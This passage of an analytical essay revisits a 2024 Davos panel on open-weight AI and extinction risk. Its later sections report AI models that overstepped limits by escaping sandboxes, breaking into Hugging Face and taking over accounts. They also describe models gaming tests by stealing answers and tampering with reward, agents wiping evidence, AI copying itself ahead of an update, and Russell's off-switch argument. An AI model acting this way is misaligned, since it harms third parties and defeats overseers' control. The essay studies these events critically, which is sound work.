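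### Proposals for a ban, and the lobbying behind them

Gomez said he did not know many people who wanted to forbid open models, but the US government did study restricting them. Biden's order asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, to review open weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) considered three approaches: restricting the weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and simply promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring because it found too little evidence of added risk from open weights to justify restrictions at the time, but it kept restriction as an option for future models.

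Other proposals might have had the effect of a ban. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for licensing developers of advanced models. Ng warned of such measures the week after Davos in his letter *AI On the Agenda at the World Economic Forum* (2024), writing that companies were pushing for testing, reporting "and perhaps even licensing requirements" on open-source software. On stage he had spoken of "a very dangerous moment", but in the letter he was encouraged by recent progress and said that many regulators now understood the need to protect basic research.

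He said on the panel that in Washington he could "almost feel" tens or hundreds of millions of dollars of lobbying, much of it intended to shut out open source. AI lobbying was growing fast. Tech Newsday's *Lobbying hits new records amidst discussions about AI* (2024) cites the research group OpenSecrets, which counted over 450 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. *AI Lobby Expands* reports more than 550 for the first half of 2024.

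Spending on AI lobbying is harder to measure. OpenSecrets' total of $957 million for 2023 also covers lobbying on other issues, so it can't support Ng's upper figure. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* later estimated that lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million in one year for work related to AI. Ng's order of magnitude was therefore plausible, though spending probably hadn't reached it when he spoke.

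Ng's account of what the money was for is much weaker. US disclosure forms list the subjects that lobbyists discussed, but they needn't state the client's position. Meta, one of the biggest spenders, reported $5.1 million across all subjects for the third quarter of 2023, against $3 million for Google and $2.3 million for Microsoft, according to Axios (2023). A news article reposted by the forum user Espiritdescali lists newcomers to AI lobbying that year, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed restrictions on open models, and two non-profits worried about dangerous AI, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Ng may have heard companies argue privately against open models, but the public records show that both sides spent money on lobbying.

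### From revocation to export controls

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He called the reporting of safety tests overly burdensome, according to CIO Dive. California and New York then passed laws that apply mainly to large companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, impose their main duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

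Neither law bans open weights. The revenue threshold gives small companies much of the protection Gomez wanted. The laws meet only half of Ng's request, because they spare start-ups but still regulate model developers instead of particular uses.

Federal policy changed again in 2026 because of a closed model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but considered it too good at finding software weaknesses for general release. In June Trump signed a new order, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes as expanding voluntary oversight of advanced models without formal licensing.

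On 12 June the government went much further, issuing an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two newer models. Fable 5 was the general version, and Mythos 5 was a version without strict biological and cyber safeguards for a few trusted organisations. According to Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply, and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the government partly relented on 26 June and lifted the directive a few days later.

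Ng opposed the controls and criticised Anthropic for restricting how Fable could be used to build competing models. He expected other countries to invest more in open alternatives, much as China had sped up its own chip industry after the US cut off supplies. Customers reacted as he predicted: Fortune (2026) reported that many more American companies were talking about open models, and that worry about relying on US models was especially common in Europe.

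The episode is good evidence for LeCun's warning about dependence on a few companies, although a government cut off access, a possibility he had not mentioned at Davos. The government could do this because Anthropic held the only copies of the weights. No directive could have recalled the weights if Anthropic had published them, a fact that both supporters of open models and supporters of restrictions can cite.

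Congress may go further still. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That is close to the licensing Ng warned about in January 2024, when it was still a remote prospect in the US.

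### Whether the basic platforms ended up open

LeCun's forecast looked strong in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1-405B as a rival to the best closed models. But the comparison with internet software was loose even then. The European Open Source AI Index notes that users had to accept Meta's own licence, which is not recognised as open source, and that Meta disclosed nothing about the training data. A year later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." Clegg's letter shows that Meta had always reserved the right to make that choice.

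By early 2025, Lee's company, 01.AI, had stopped training the largest models itself and was building services for businesses on open-weight models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. This supports Lee's argument that open models keep small companies in business, but it weakens his suggestion that such companies might compete by keeping their own foundation models closed.

Chinese developers now publish the best open-weight models, which are some months behind the best closed ones. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, in December 2026 as an American alternative. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests.

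Anyone can build on a capable open model, which is most of what Koller asked for. But the most capable systems are still closed, and the open ones exist because particular companies decided to pay for them. Ng's view that openness is a choice has held up better than LeCun's view that basic platforms naturally become open.

### Misuse and the case for restricting weights

When TIME asked about misuse, LeCun cited a new study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. He said it had found that current models did not make it easier to work out recipes for biological weapons. In the study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, teams played non-state attackers and planned an attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. Experts then rated how workable the plans were, and the ratings showed no statistically significant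 difference between the two groups.

LeCun's summary was somewhat too strong. RAND tested so few teams that it could have missed a modest effect, and it studied planning, not laboratory work. LeCun did tell TIME that future systems were "a different story", and in computer security such systems arrived within about two years. Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing its models as powerful, but the government took the danger of Mythos seriously enough to change its policy.

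Closed models don't prevent misuse either. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. But Anthropic could see the activity and close the accounts, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do when people run it on their own computers.

The case for restricting weights is most convincing here. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw a release that turns out to be dangerous. The kind of monitoring NTIA recommended may also come too late. NTIA acknowledged that the evidence for a restriction might appear only after models with the dangerous capability were released.

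LeCun replied that open release speeds up progress for everyone, so "the bad guys always trail behind". According to DailyAI's *Meta releases Llama 3.1 models, sticks with open strategy*, Zuckerberg made the argument more specific in July 2024, writing that if everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power can keep bad actors in check. He added that secrecy would not stop countries like China from getting the models, because models are easy to steal.

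More computing power helps defenders who can find and repair weaknesses before attackers use them. It helps less if attackers get the same model on the same day, since they need only one weakness that nobody has fixed. Anthropic instead gave Mythos first to a group of companies that run critical infrastructure. This serves LeCun's own aim of keeping defenders ahead, but it works only while the weights stay closed. If open models arrive a few months later, that leaves time to repair a good deal of software but very little time to develop and distribute a vaccine.

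## Extinction risk: what was said around the session and what has happened since

The panelists did not discuss extinction risk during the session. Ten days later, on 26 January 2024, a TIME interviewer asked LeCun why he had called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "preposterous", and he gave his reasons.

### LeCun's case in TIME

LeCun first said that it is a fallacy to think an intelligent system wants to take control. He said that the smartest people do not want to dominate others, and that he had no desire to be anyone's boss. Humans who do have that drive got it from evolution, he argued, because we live in hierarchies, while orangutans are not social and have no use for it. The interviewer objected that people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. That is a good reason to worry about who will own AI, but it does not refute LeCun's narrower claim,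 because being intelligent and wanting power are different traits.

The orangutans are a poor example for him, though. People have pushed them towards extinction mainly by clearing forest for farmland and timber, and few of those people wanted to rule over the animals.

A machine could likewise do great harm while pursuing something else. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes this argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot succeeds with probability q if it keeps running, and people switch it off first with probability p. Its chance of success is then:

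q × (1 − p)

The robot can raise this to q by making sure nobody can switch it off. The same calculation works for almost any goal, and for similar reasons the robot would benefit from collecting money, computing power and access to other machines. None of this requires the robot to have a survival instinct or a wish for power.

Russell's argument is also the best reply to LeCun's second argument, that AI will be subservient because "We set their goals". LeCun said it would be stupid to build in a drive to dominate, and that nobody would buy the result. But Russell's robot resists being switched off even though its goal is only to fetch coffee. The argument assumes that the robot is capable enough to notice it can resist, and that its goal gives too little weight to letting people switch it off. Designers would avoid the problem if they could reliably give that enough weight, and the real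 disagreement between LeCun and the researchers who fear extinction is whether they can.

LeCun expected "a long, arduous process" in which engineers make systems more powerful and add guardrails as they go. He called it preposterous that a gigantic computer would take over the world a minute after someone turns it on. He repeated the argument in Seoul in October 2026. According to 박, he said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no superpowered system can suddenly appear and rule humanity, and that with proper safety standards, AI development is safer than building jets.

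Gradual progress helps only if the guardrails improve as fast as the systems. The comparison with jets also overlooks that aircraft makers have to satisfy a regulator before their planes carry passengers, while AI companies face no such requirement. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that California and New York require AI companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. LeCun told TIME that the question was whether there is a way for AI to go right, and there may well be, but developers also have to follow it.

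LeCun's last argument, made when the interviewer asked what would happen if someone who wanted to dominate gave that goal to a machine, was that "smarter, good AIs" would take down bad ones, as police and armies do. The interviewer pointed out that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would lose in a world of open models. LeCun replied that in the US anyone can buy a gun. "And that's going well?" the interviewer asked, and LeCun said guns were a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI. This hardly answered the interviewer, who was asking what happens when dangerous tools are widespread. The argument also depends on the second one, because a police AI that is smarter than the rogue has to be under control itself.

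### Objective-driven AI

LeCun described a way to keep such systems under control on the World Economic Forum podcast from Davos. He called it objective-driven AI. The system plans with a world model, but its plan must satisfy a set of guardrails as well as reach the goal. If s(a) is the state the system predicts after the sequence of actions a, one can write its task as:

choose a to minimise goal cost(s(a)), while every guardrail cost(s(a)) stays within its limit

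The goal cost measures how far the predicted state is from what people asked for, and each guardrail cost measures one kind of harm. LeCun said these systems, once they worked, would be "controllable, safe". In the same interview he said AI would eventually be smarter than us and that the consequences were "really hard to predict", which is hard to reconcile with his confidence that it will be safe.

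LeCun's design has an advantage over language models because it would check every plan before acting, whereas a language model learns caution in training and may not apply it in a new situation. But the check would cover only harms that the world model predicts and the guardrails describe. Russell's robot, for example, would need a guardrail about letting people switch it off, worded so that even a very capable planner could not satisfy the wording and still avoid being switched off. The robot experiments since Davos tested whether systems could plan towards a goal, not whether guardrails would work.

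### The other panelists

Ng was as dismissive as LeCun but argued the point less. In his letter *AI On the Agenda at the World Economic Forum*, he wrote that in many hours of conversation about AI and regulation he had heard "only one person" bring up extinction, and that the conversation soon moved on. He called extinction "overwhelmingly unlikely" and was cautiously optimistic that the fear was fading. He blamed the earlier alarm on misleading comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. Conversations at Davos partly reflect what worries governments and companies, but they are very weak evidence of what is dangerous.

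At Davos in 2025, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, directly challenged Ng. According to *Davos Day 3*, John Stackhouse's account of the meeting, Ng compared AI to a laptop, risky only in the wrong hands, and said it cannot defy the laws of physics or build a factory. Bengio called it "a super-human machine, not a laptop". He argued that it can make other tools and its own decisions, and cited recent cases of AI systems copying themselves ahead of an update. Ng wanted more experiments, with people watching closely and correcting mistakes, while Bengio wanted more work on control. Stackhouse thought the audience was evenly divided.

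Gomez had a more immediate fear. Asked on the World Economic Forum podcast what scared him, he named the 2024 elections. He expected people to use bots that nobody could tell from humans to make an idea look more popular than it was, and he wanted social media platforms to verify that their users were human. On stage, Koller and Lee described the danger not as extinction but as control of AI by a few companies.

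### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. OpenAI (2026) reports that it gave a test called ExploitGym to several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To see their full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and left off the filters its products use. The models worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and could reach only an internal service for installing software.

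The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into the company's systems and took the answers from its database. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and stealing the answers defeated the purpose of the test. Some of their actions fit Russell's argument on a small scale, because they gathered resources for a goal that had nothing to do with power. They used exposed login details to take over outside accounts, then used one account as a relay and another to store data. Booth reports that they also moved the infrastructure coordinating the attack between online services to keep it running. But OpenAI's account does not describe any attempt to prevent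 people from switching them off.

OpenAI at first treated the breach mainly as a security problem. It later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" on hard tasks, meaning methods their developers did not intend.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found three break-ins by Claude models and later a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers all four. An outside partner had built the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had left the connection open by mistake, so Claude did not have to escape from anything. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

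Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models. One is motivated reasoning, since Claude may have explained away signs that the systems it was attacking were real. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also blames the set-up, because in one case the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

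An experiment in the same report bears closely on LeCun's claim that people set AI's goals. Anthropic suspected that models learn such behaviour from faulty training tasks that reward cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real tasks on which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly.

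People chose all of those tasks, but nobody asked for a model that would do these things. The experiment is strong evidence that developers can unintentionally give a system a harmful tendency, although Anthropic deliberately chose flawed tasks and the attacks were simulated. It also partly supports LeCun, because the comparison suggests that more careful training can prevent much of this tendency.

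Anthropic's record on guardrails is similarly mixed. By spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use, reinstating the flagged tasks only after repairs. This is the gradual correction LeCun had in mind, but some faulty tasks still got through, and Anthropic suspects they contributed to the break-ins.

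Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, described milder cases. Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal, but it cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

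### LeCun's reply

LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about these incidents and that they were "totally preventable". He said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and said many AI companies did not understand cybersecurity.

He is largely right about the sandboxes. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure", and that OpenAI's was never truly sealed because the models could connect to the software service. Anthropic's partner had left the internet connected. But insecure sandboxes cannot explain what happened in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence.

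The claim that the agents did as they were asked is harder to defend. If they did, an instruction to do well on a test was enough to cause a break-in at another company, which illustrates Russell's warning about the gap between what people ask for and what they want. If they did not, people do not fully control what these systems pursue. Neither possibility fits well with LeCun's assurance in 2024 that AI would be subservient because we set its goals.

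LeCun has a better defence in his own design, which makes the limits part of the objective. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". That is a small step towards his guardrails, although a language model can still disregard an instruction. He could also point out that good AI helped against bad AI, since Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the attack, and used open models to reconstruct it. However, this help came only after the intruders had got in.

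Some critics of the AI companies also blame people rather than machines. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that talk of rogue agents hides decisions by OpenAI's management, which a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now investigating. They are probably right about responsibility, but careless management of a much more capable system could be as dangerous as a machine with bad aims.

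The break-ins are good evidence that companies failed to contain and monitor their models, and that the models ignored limits any employee would have understood. They are not evidence of a drive to dominate, because the models were trying to complete tests. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, but that rate depends on how often a tester leaves the internet connected, and no one can use it to calculate how likely a far more capable system is to kill everyone. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, drew a more limited lesson when he asked Booth what to expect from much more powerful models if developers could not contain these.

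### The fear that did not fade

Ng hoped that people would stop worrying about extinction, but some were still worried less than three years later. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote in a widely shared post that employees of both companies sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), AI researchers backed an extinction warning from a former Anthropic researcher, and the Pentagon rejected it.

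ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 12 September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He wanted the industry to slow down. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said the idea that AI could wipe out humanity was nonsense.

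Ng was therefore wrong about the fear of extinction, but he may still be right about the risk, since a belief can spread without being true. The break-ins do weaken his comparison with a laptop, because a laptop does not try to escape.

LeCun told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded". He blamed much of the alarm on effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long worried about AI, and said its followers in AI companies suffered from paranoia. In these remarks he attacked the people giving the warnings but did not answer Russell's argument. He also called the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, it is less likely that Amodei and Altman are giving them to sell their products.
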